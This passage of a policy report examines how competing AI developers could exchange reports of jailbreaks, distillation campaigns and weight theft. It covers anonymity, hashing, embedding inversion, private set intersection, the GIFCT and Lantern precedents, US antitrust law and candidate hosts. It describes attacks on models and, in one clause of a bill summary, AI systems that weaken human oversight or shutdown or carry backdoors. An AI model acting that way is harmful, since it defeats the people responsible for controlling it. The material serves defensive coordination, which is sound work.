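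An analyst can also merge several members' cases into one report. This makes it easier to guess a company that was involved. If three of the six developers have seen the same proxy service, an uninvolved member that suspects a particular rival has a 3 in 5 chance of being right, up from 1 in 5 for a report with one sender. But merging hides which details belong to which company, so nobody can tell which of the three overlooked the accounts for a month. It is also less embarrassing to be one of three victims than the only one. The first victim of a new attack has no other cases to merge with, however, and its warning is often the most urgent.

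Adding members helps hide a report's sender only if the new members could plausibly have sent it, as with reports about phishing or a flaw in shared software. For such reports, adding twenty small AI companies to the six would cut a recipient's chance of guessing the sender at random from 1 in 5 to 1 in 25. But a start-up is an unlikely target for a distillation campaign as large as those against Claude, so recipients of a report on such a campaign would immediately rule out the newcomers. Each new member is also another place from which a report can leak.

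### Hashes and embeddings

Developers can sometimes find a common attacker without sending a report, by comparing lists of suspicious accounts. Some methods let them do this without showing the lists.

The simplest method is to exchange hashes. Two developers that hash the same email address get the same fingerprint, so they can find the match without sending the address itself. An exact hash matches only identical items, so one extra dot in the address prevents a match unless both companies first agree to remove dots. Hashing also protects predictable data poorly. The older, more common type of network address has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer that tests a billion per second can hash them all in under five seconds and identify every address on a shared list. Adding a secret key to the hashing step stops outsiders from doing this, but not the members who hold the key.

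To recognize a reworded jailbreak, developers need a comparison that tolerates differences. Similarity hashes allow this for images and video, and developers could use embeddings for text. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A developer could send a jailbreak's embedding, and a rival could search its records for prompts with similar ones.

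Unfortunately, an attacker can often recover a text from its embedding. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one model to guess the text and a second to correct the guess. After each correction, they embedded the new guess and checked whether the result was closer to the original embedding. With one of OpenAI's commercial embedding models, up to five corrections recovered 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces. For instructions about health, the figure was 47.4%, perhaps because many follow a standard pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...".

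Those texts were all 60 to 80 characters long, and a jailbreak that runs over many messages would be much harder to recover word for word. But an attacker may not need every word. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes an attack that doesn't have to be trained separately for each embedding model. The attack revealed sensitive information from over 80% of a collection of real company emails. Developers should therefore protect an embedding of a jailbreak almost as carefully as the jailbreak itself.

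### Private set intersection, step by step

Private set intersection is a family of methods for finding the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. One well-known version works because two secret steps give the same result in either order.

Suppose developer A suspects three accounts, registered as ana, bo and cy, and developer B suspects bo, di and ed. Both use the same public rule to turn each name into a number. A chooses a secret number, 3, and B chooses 5. Each company raises its numbers to the power of its secret, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. The companies then swap results, and each repeats the calculation on the other's results using its own secret.

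For example, bo becomes 3. A calculates 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. B then calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. Starting from B's list, B calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13, and A then calculates 13³ = 2,197, which also leaves 12.

| Account | Suspected by | Number | After the first secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ana | A | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| bo | A | 3 | 4 | 12 |
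| cy | A | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| bo | B | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| di | B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| ed | B | 13 | 4 | 18 |

Only 12 appears in both companies' final results. Each company returns the other's numbers in the order it received them, so both know that the match is bo. A has also seen B's 2 and 4, but can't trace them to di and ed without B's secret. With numbers this small, A could try every secret, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impossible in practice. A still learns how many accounts B suspects.

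The method can't detect false entries in the lists. A could add its entire customer list and learn which of its customers B suspects. If B did the same, each would learn which customers they share, which would be valuable to a sales team. Arpaci and colleagues warn that even versions designed to resist cheating are still vulnerable to false entries. Developers would need to agree on which accounts may go on a list, limit its length, and let an auditor check it afterwards.

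### More than two companies

Six developers could compare lists in fifteen separate pairs, or use a method for groups. Arpaci and colleagues built a group method that finds network addresses seen by at least three institutions. Each institution turns an address into one point on a curve whose shape depends on the address and a key that the institutions share. A central computer can check whether three points fit one curve of the agreed kind, as points from the same address do. Any two points fit some curve of that kind, so points from only one or two institutions reveal nothing to the computer about the address.

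A test of the method used a week of real connection records from Canadian universities and other institutions. On average, 33 institutions took part each hour, the longest list had about 144,000 addresses, and the central computer found the matches in 170 seconds. A group of six would be much easier to handle because the computer checks every possible trio of participants, and six participants form only 20 trios, compared with 5,456 for 33.

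The central computer also learns which institutions share each match, though not the address. The method assumes that everyone follows the rules. For the universities, an outside address that contacted three of them in the same hour was a good sign of an attack. That would be a poor test for AI developers, because many honest businesses buy from several of them. Developers would have to limit the comparison to accounts they already suspect. Even then, a threshold of three would miss a distiller who used only two providers.

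Other recent results suggest that computing costs are manageable for account lists:

- In *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026), ten parties with about a million items each needed 8.8 seconds and 1,140 megabytes of traffic, with protection against up to eight cheats. This method finds only items that are on every list.
- *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) took 45 seconds to find items on at least five of ten lists, each with 65,536 entries.

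Private matching of reworded prompts is much further off. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) presents a method for finding near matches, but tests it only on items described by at most 16 numbers. The OpenAI embeddings that Elaasar and Lopes attacked each have 1,536.

None of these methods makes a company anonymous to its partner, since both know whom they are comparing lists with. The methods also show only that an entry matches, so two developers that find bo on both lists still have to talk to work out what bo was doing.

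### What rival platforms already do

For years, internet companies have run two large schemes for sharing information, one about terrorist material and the other about child sexual abuse. In both, competitors help each other recognise harmful users or content without handing over their own systems.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. When one platform finds a propaganda video, it can add the video's hash, which other platforms can use to check for copies. According to GIFCT (2025), the database held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024, and GIFCT had 33 members. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among the seven members that joined in 2025.

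A GIFCT hash carries no link to the platform where the content appeared. Anonymity is easy to preserve because a terrorist video contains nothing about the design of the site that hosted it. A jailbreak can reveal which model it targeted because it was written to defeat that particular model's safeguards.

The database also shows how hard shared data is to check. Members can record whether they agree with a hash's label, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. About 76% of the labels that describe behaviour were for "glorification" of terrorist acts. Just Security's *GIFCT Possibly the Most Important Acronym You've Never Heard Of* calls this one of the most ambiguous categories and objects that outsiders can't review the content behind the hashes. In a letter published by the digital-rights network APC, several civil-society groups refused to apply for seats on GIFCT's advisory committee,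 partly because of the database. An AI centre that exchanged only hashes of suspicious accounts could expect similar complaints from customers who lost access and couldn't find out why.

Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023 to fight child sexual exploitation, is closer to what AI developers need because its members also share details of accounts. Members first sign a legal agreement with each other. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 shared signals that year, including 574,702 web links and 369,230 hashes, but only 6,941 pieces of account information. Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts as a result, in addition to any action taken by the companies that sent the signals.

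The Tech Coalition's case studies show why context matters. Meta shared signals and background about a man suspected of selling abuse material, and the payments company Block found 18 connected Cash App accounts. The Tech Coalition says Block would have struggled to recognise the payments as suspicious without that background. In another case, the file-hosting company MEGA checked a link from Meta, closed four accounts, found more accounts, and sent new signals back.

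Lantern also makes free riding visible. Of its 31 member companies, 15 shared signals in 2025, up from eight the year before, and the report names eight that do not yet contribute regularly, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom. It is unclear whether publishing the names makes anyone contribute more. Banks and payment companies are expected only to receive signals, so a member that contributes none is not necessarily free riding.

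Sharing signals carries serious risks even when the purpose is narrow and the members are named. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* warns that companies may share mistaken signals, that several companies may then act against the same person, and that the scheme could expand beyond its original purpose. Lantern therefore requires each recipient to investigate before acting. BSR also worries that small companies may rely on other members' signals and neglect their own checks, much like the companies in Gordon and colleagues' model that cut their security spending. Old signals are also a problem because recipients may already have dealt with the activity.

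### Should the sender be anonymous at all?

Named sharing lets a recipient question the sender directly. A developer that can't reproduce a jailbreak can call the sender's testers and find out within an hour that it used the wrong version of a prompt. An anonymous sender can answer through the centre's analyst, but that is slower, and each answer is another clue to its identity.

Putting names on reports also lets members see who contributes. As in the earlier worked example, sharing is easier to sustain when companies quickly notice that a partner has stopped. A centre could keep individual reports anonymous and publish each member's total. Annual totals would be safer than monthly ones, because if only one company sent reports in March, the March totals would identify it as the sender of all of them.

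The best argument for anonymity is that companies would otherwise never send some reports. A company whose weights have been stolen may fear embarrassment, a regulator's questions or a lawsuit. It has less reason to hide a distillation campaign, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of such campaigns under their own names. But a group of six can't keep the victim of a weight theft anonymous for long. Rivals would want to know whose weights were stolen, and each unaffected member would have a reason to say that its own were safe. Once the other five had done so, the group would know who sent the report, and the sender would get no credit for reporting the theft.

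For six developers, named sharing under a contract therefore looks like the better default. The contract can limit who inside each company learns the sender's name and forbid using it in sales or public statements. An anonymous route through an analyst is worth having for a member that would otherwise stay silent, as long as the analyst is honest about how likely the others are to guess the sender. Airlines have less need to choose between the two, because a group of 155 can keep many reports anonymous.

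A contract does little about the other two fears. Named reports create a record of what each company knew and when. A regulator or an opponent in a lawsuit may ask for that record, though whether they can get it depends on the law.

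## Does the law let competing developers exchange attack reports?

American law probably lets competing developers exchange technical reports of attacks if they leave out prices and product plans. However, it firmly protects only the sharing of ordinary cyber-threat information, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Jailbreaks and distillation fit the Act poorly, and it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. A July 2026 bill would shield more kinds of AI reports from antitrust claims, but Congress has not passed it.

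### Which exchanges are suspect

Antitrust law tries to stop competitors from cooperating at their customers' expense. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts usually judge such agreements in one of two ways. Agreements to fix prices or divide up a market, for example, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

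If two developers told each other which network addresses a distiller was using, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. It would have trouble finding any harm to customers, and the developers could easily explain the benefit. An agreement on what to charge for using their models, however, would be illegal per se, even if they spent the extra money on safety.

Exchanging information can be unlawful even if nobody agrees on a price, because it can help rivals predict each other's next moves. Courts worry more when there are few sellers, when the information is recent, and when it concerns prices, costs or plans. There are few frontier developers, and an attack report has to be recent to be useful. So a lawyer who reviews a report will mostly check whether it reveals prices, costs or plans.

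A description of a jailbreak, with its class and a few test cases, contains nothing about prices or plans. A warning about a "capability of concern", one of the Frontier Model Forum's three categories, is riskier because it shows rivals roughly what the developer will soon sell. Including the release date would increase the risk. Leaving sensitive internals out of a report therefore protects the sender legally as well as commercially.

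The legal risk also depends on how recipients respond to a report. If six developers read a report about a proxy service and each decides on its own to ban it, they have acted independently. If they agree to ban it together, the service could sue them for a group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. They could easily defend a ban on a proven fraudster, but not a ban on an honest reseller they had misidentified. The safest arrangement is for a centre to pass on evidence and leave each member to investigate and decide, as Lantern does.

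Besides government enforcers, customers and rivals can bring antitrust claims, and they can normally recover three times their losses if they win. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against sharing reports even when they expect to win in court, because the company would bear the cost of the lawsuit while much of the benefit of a report goes to its rivals. Neither Felstead nor the bill's supporters cite a case in which a court punished companies for exchanging attack reports.

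### What the enforcers have said

Companies in older industries also feared that sharing information about ordinary cyberattacks could break antitrust law. On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce that law, issued a joint statement to reassure them. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) quotes its main message, that antitrust law is not and should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies reasoned that such information is usually technical and limited in type. According to the Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*, they contrasted it with competitively sensitive information such as prices, output and business plans.

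However, Venable noted that the statement provides no safe harbour, meaning a guarantee that companies which follow certain rules won't be liable. It also does not reduce liability under privacy law, as Braverman (2014) pointed out in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue, because the statement only describes how two federal agencies see the law.

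The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told the agencies that the statement focuses on information such as threat signatures and network addresses and does not adequately cover jailbreaks or data poisoning. The agencies' reasoning seems to apply to most jailbreak reports, since they are technical too. But a jailbreak is also a flaw in the product that AI developers compete to sell, and the agencies weren't considering that in 2014.

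In 2000 the two agencies published more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew them in December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI, and offered no replacement. They said the withdrawal did not affect the 2014 statement. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became chair, voted against the withdrawal.

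In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute and several other groups asked them to cover AI security. The agencies had still issued nothing on the subject when Schnabel and Crane, who support the July bill, wrote *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* for Just Security after the bill's introduction.

A company can also ask about a specific plan by requesting a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. Schnabel and Crane object that the answer often takes months, which is far too slow during an attack. The delay would matter less to a permanent centre, which could ask once about its standing rules before it received any reports. The answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, but it would give cautious lawyers the agency's view in writing.

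### What the 2015 Act protects

In December 2015, Congress went further than the agencies. Under the 2015 Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes. A defensive measure might be a rule that blocks an attacker's network address. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the Act does not require anyone to share information or act on what they receive.

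The other protections bear on the fear that a named report will create a record for regulators and opponents in court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) and WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) describe several:

- Companies are protected from liability for sharing that follows the Act's rules.
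- Information shared under the Act is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, so a journalist can't obtain it from an agency with a freedom-of-information request.
- The government can make only limited use of the information to enforce regulations.
- Sharing a document does not waive an existing legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice.

It is less clear how well the Act protects a report from an opponent in a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service mentions court proceedings as an example of the disclosure the Act guards against. But the Act's privilege rule only preserves protection a document already had. An engineer's ordinary description of an attack may never have been privileged, so a developer can't count on a court to keep it secret.

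To get these protections, a company must also remove personal information, but only details that it knows are not directly related to a threat. A developer could include the email address that a distiller used to open accounts, but would have to delete the names of honest customers who used the same proxy service.

### Why AI reports may fall outside it

The Act defines a threat as something that endangers an information system or the data on it. An intruder who uses an engineer's stolen password to reach the model weights clearly fits this definition, so developers can report attempted thefts much as airlines report intrusions.

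A jailbreak is harder to classify. Suppose a customer with a valid account uses prompts to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The customer has not broken into anything, the computers are working normally, and the danger is to other people. A developer's lawyer could argue that the Act covers methods of defeating a security control, and that the model's safeguard is a security control. The argument is respectable, but a company that relied on it before a court had accepted it would be taking a risk.

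Distillation has a similar problem, since the attacker sends requests and gets answers like any other customer. The Act also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. This exclusion may not apply to most distillation campaigns, because they often use fraudulent accounts and commercial access. But distillation is usually defined as a violation of the provider's terms, so a cautious lawyer would at least hesitate to rely on the Act.

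People who know the Act well disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the July bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, claims that AI threat-sharing has no protection equivalent to that for cyber threats. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat intelligence, sees a smaller gap. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, though he would "absolutely" want Congress to add distillation attacks. Daniel's view seems more accurate, particularly for the network addresses and account details in a distillation report, which look like ordinary indicators.

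### A law that keeps expiring

Congress originally passed the Act with a ten-year term. It has since lapsed twice, and each renewal has been short. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and the legal blog Inside Privacy give the dates of the first two, and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the third.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires for the first time |
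| 12 November 2025 | Congress renews it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act expires again |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress renews it until 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extends it until 11 December 2026 |

The Trump administration and members of both parties support a long renewal. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. He wants any long extension to bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the past conduct of agencies, including CISA, and has little to do with companies exchanging attack reports.

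Supporters have tried to bypass him by using the annual defence bill. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups, including some from aviation, asked Congress to include a ten-year extension of the information-sharing law in the bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version includes one and the Senate version does not.

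Another stopgap is more likely in the short term. As of 30 November, Congress had still not passed one (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Mike Rounds expected a temporary funding bill that would run until February or March. The last such bill also extended the Act, so the next one may too, but Congress would have to include the extension. If Congress misses the deadline, the Act will lapse for a third time.

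The earlier lapses seem to have done less damage than some people feared. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share, and even that the market for cybersecurity services could collapse. Daniel, whose members share threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. An AI centre would be new, and its members' lawyers would write its rules without knowing whether the Act would still be in force when it opened.

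### How careful developers have been

The best evidence that antitrust law affects what frontier developers tell each other is congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, quoted by Schnabel and Crane. He said members had to be fairly conservative "to even have a conversation about how to identify distillation", and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

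The Forum also says that its exchange complies with antitrust law. Both statements can be true, since the members' lawyers may have made the exchange lawful by keeping it so narrow. Meserole's distinction between identifying and countering distillation also makes legal sense. Members are exchanging facts when they compare suspicious accounts, but they are making an agreement if they decide together how to treat those accounts.

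Antitrust law has limited American companies' cooperation against distillation but has not prevented it. Anthropic was sharing technical indicators with other labs by February 2026, and OpenAI gave the Forum information about the campaign it shut down in July. Schnabel and Crane therefore overstate the problem when they write that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation.

It is harder to tell how much of the remaining silence the law explains. Schnabel and Crane say that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their lawyers' antitrust fears, but outsiders can't check this. Schnabel and Crane also accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part. Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to publicly released ones. A simpler explanation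 is that neither wanted to show a competitor its next product.

Even some supporters of a new law suspect that companies may use the legal risk as an excuse. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that once companies can coordinate without that risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

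### The July 2026 bill, clause by clause

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914) would create an antitrust exemption specifically for AI. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026. The list of endorsers published by Senator Schiff's office includes the health sector's ISAC and only one frontier developer, Google.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* contains two exemptions, one for exchanging information or assistance and one for agreeing to delay or limit AI development or release. A centre for attack reports would need only the first.

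**Covered risks.** The exemption applies only to six kinds of risk. In plain terms, an AI system might:

- be stolen, distilled or weaponised by a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran), or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
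- disrupt critical infrastructure, with significant effects on security or public health
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee it or shut it down
- improve itself, or help improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that takes place for the benefit, at the direction or under the control of a covered nation or an entity it controls.

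Unauthorised access includes copying weights, planting a backdoor, and systematically querying a model to copy its abilities. This fills the most obvious gap in the 2015 Act. The table compares how the two texts would probably apply to different reports, although a court could read either differently.

| Report | 2015 Act | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses of intruders who tried to steal weights | Covered | Covered if a covered nation is behind it or the theft could lead to another listed harm |
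| Jailbreak that produces working attack code | Uncertain | Covered if the help is substantial |
| Jailbreak that produces rude jokes | Uncertain | Not covered |
| Distillation directed by the Chinese government | Uncertain; account details have the best chance | Covered |
| Distillation by an independent foreign company | Uncertain; account details have the best chance | Covered only if it is for a covered nation's benefit or could lead to another listed harm |
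| Fake profiles on dating apps | Probably not covered | Not covered |

Distillation by an independent company could be the most important of these. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are Chinese companies, but that alone does not show that the Chinese government owns, controls or directs them, or that they copied models for its benefit. A developer that couldn't prove any of this would have to argue that the copied abilities created one of the other dangers. That argument would be fairly easy to make about Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills, but harder to make about a campaign aimed at customer-service skills.

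Sharing a report that falls outside the exemption is not automatically illegal. Developers could still exchange warnings about romance fraud, for example, under the rule of reason, as they can today.

Companies must exchange the information in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the definition of that phrase allows an "insubstantial" part of the activity to have other purposes. This leaves some room for a report that incidentally helps a recipient's business, such as a jailbreak report that lets the recipient improve a filter and release a product sooner. Anthropic or OpenAI would find it harder to argue that reports about distillation qualify, because protecting revenue is a substantial reason to stop it.

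**Internal controls.** A recipient keeps the exemption only if it uses the information for security and has reasonable controls to limit other uses. For example, it could restrict access to its security team and log who opens each report. The Forum's nine permitted uses already set similar limits. Under the bill, a recipient that passed a rival's jailbreak to its sales staff would lose its protection, but a sender that had acted in good faith would apparently keep its own.

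**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. This discourages abuse, but it gives companies less certainty than the word "exemption" suggests, because they might have to go through an expensive lawsuit to use it. They would therefore have good reason to record why they sent each report.

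The bill's clause on exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. A joint decision to cut off a reseller might count as a boycott, so the bill may not fully solve the problem that Meserole described. It would clearly help members work out who is distilling their models, but they might still have to respond separately.

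The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies fail to prove their defence. The court could also stop the conduct if the Attorney General shows that it is reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if the companies meant well. A badly protected store of working jailbreaks from six developers might meet that test.

The sponsors changed this part of the proposal after Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version as an amendment to the defence bill in June. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would also have let the FTC seek injunctions, and would have let either agency act against companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July text leaves out the FTC and explicitly adds distillation to the first category of risk.

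Unlike the 2015 Act, the bill deals almost entirely with antitrust. It would not protect attack reports from freedom-of-information requests, limit what regulators do with them, or change privacy law. If the 2015 Act lapsed and the bill passed, developers could exchange jailbreaks with less fear of an antitrust suit but would lose most of their other protections.

By mid-November, Congress had not enacted the bill, and antitrust experts were still debating whether AI companies should have an exemption. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

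### The dispute over agreed delays

The second exemption would let developers agree to delay or limit the release, training or use of AI if the agreement's only purpose is to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. Companies that only exchange information would not have to notify anyone. The bill's list of conduct it does not permit, such as boycotts and market allocation, applies only to exchanging information, but agreed delays would still have to be solely for reducing a covered risk.

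An agreement among competitors to delay is much harder to defend under existing law, because agreeing to produce less is a classic antitrust violation. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available but admits that a court could easily treat it as a restriction on output.

Schnabel and Crane argue that some delays only work if developers agree on them. If one company restricts a powerful model to trusted partners, a distiller can copy a rival's similar model instead. A company might also want to give the government more than 30 days to test a model before release, but fear falling behind competitors that don't. Schnabel and Crane think the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. They are not neutral, since they developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on the bill.

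Most of the opposition concerns delays. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down or coordinate releases for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a public-safety defence of engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

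*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". An exemption does risk protecting incumbents. If the three leading developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months, each could keep selling its current model without worrying that the other two would overtake it. That would harm customers even if the safety concern was sincere.

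Some lawyers think companies exaggerate how much the law restricts them. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. That room may be of little use if company lawyers are afraid to use it. Schnabel and Crane concede that the 2015 Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but they say it made the law far clearer.

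The September 2026 lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic* also involves a claim about slowing development, so it is unlikely to settle whether developers may warn each other about attacks.

The objections to agreed delays apply much less to exchanging attack reports, which does not reduce what anyone sells. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks's office, Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, acknowledged that sharing between rivals can threaten competition but thought the bill kept the danger small. Congress could pass the exemption for sharing without the one for agreed delays, and that would give an AI centre most of what it needs from antitrust law. By putting both in one bill, the sponsors have exposed the less controversial sharing exemption to objections that are mainly about delays.

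### Other legal risks

The 2015 Act protects the confidentiality of commercial information that companies share with agencies, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. If the Act lapses, companies would have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for confidential business information, and they might have to argue over individual documents. The FAA's order protecting voluntary safety reports does not cover AI developers.

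Group meetings with officials raise a separate problem, because federal law generally requires committees that advise the government to hold open meetings. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave companies and agencies a way to meet privately, until the Department of Homeland Security ended it in March 2025. ANCHOR-CI is its successor. An AI centre that wanted officials to join its discussions would need to confirm that ANCHOR-CI's rules cover AI developers, or brief the officials separately.

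**Privacy.** When the 2015 Act doesn't cover a misuse report, a developer needs another legal basis for giving a rival the identifiers in it, such as an email address or payment card. For a user in Europe, the developer would have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows some sharing to prevent fraud but requires companies to limit it to what is necessary. That limit is another reason to leave whole conversations out of reports.

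**Export control.** American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Frontier developers employ people from many countries, so a report could reach a foreign national within minutes. Sharing a distiller's network address should cause no difficulty, but sharing technical details of an unreleased model or a working cyberweapon might. The rules can also change suddenly, as when the Commerce Department briefly banned foreign nationals from using Fable in June. A centre could reduce the risk by keeping these technical details out of its general reports.

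An American antitrust exemption would not bind the European Commission. The European Union has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, which can apply to American companies whose conduct affects European markets. As in the United States, sharing reports about attackers carries much less legal risk than sharing information about prices or future products. A centre with European members would still need advice on both American and European competition law.

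The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Warning other developers does not satisfy this duty. If a company warns its rivals about a stolen model two weeks before it tells the AI Office, the warning could become evidence that the company reported late.

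## Who should run an AI centre, and who should be admitted?

American law leaves developers fairly free to exchange attack reports, but it does not determine who should receive them. The US government, the older ISACs, the Frontier Model Forum or a new alliance led by the chip maker NVIDIA could host an AI centre. The choice has mattered more since June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models three days after their release because another company had reported a jailbreak.

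### The possible hosts

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC and gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing office. Cybersecurity Dive notes that this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. The best argument for a government-led centre is its reach. If a developer finds criminals using its model to write malware that targets hospital systems, it may not know whom to call, but federal agencies can warn hospitals the same day.

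The main weakness is that the centre does not exist. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo with several options was still circulating among agencies, and he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had and to balance government and industry leadership. There has been no public sign of progress since.

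CISA has also lost influence within the government. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Geller reported that CISA had no visible role in it (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026) and was still absent a month later (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). These reports would be useful, but they would come from victims of AI-powered attacks, not from developers whose models were attacked.

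The IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, thinks a new body is unnecessary. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums, and the government can already send it intelligence. The government also has some channels for sharing information. In January 2025 CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security.

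This argument works well for attacks that use AI, and also for attempts to steal weights, which look much like any other intrusion. It is much weaker for attacks on the models themselves, because an analyst used to malware may not be able to tell whether a jailbreak is dangerous, and most IT-ISAC members could do nothing about it. The IT-ISAC also has an obvious interest in avoiding a new competitor.

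The six members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks under a signed agreement, so the Forum could expand sooner than another organisation could set up a centre. But the companies that send the reports also fund the Forum, sit on its board and decide what the public learns. A start-up might reasonably wonder whether an organisation run by its largest competitors would treat it fairly.

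None of these bodies could easily tell developers what intelligence agencies know. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where government and companies would combine what they know about how hostile groups and states try to acquire and use dangerous AI capabilities. Hersman is most worried about biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies have established ways to warn each other about them, but biological misuse is rare and has no such channel. An agency might know, for example, that a foreign weapons programme is stuck on one step in growing a pathogen. A developer would need to be told this before it could watch for questions about that step.

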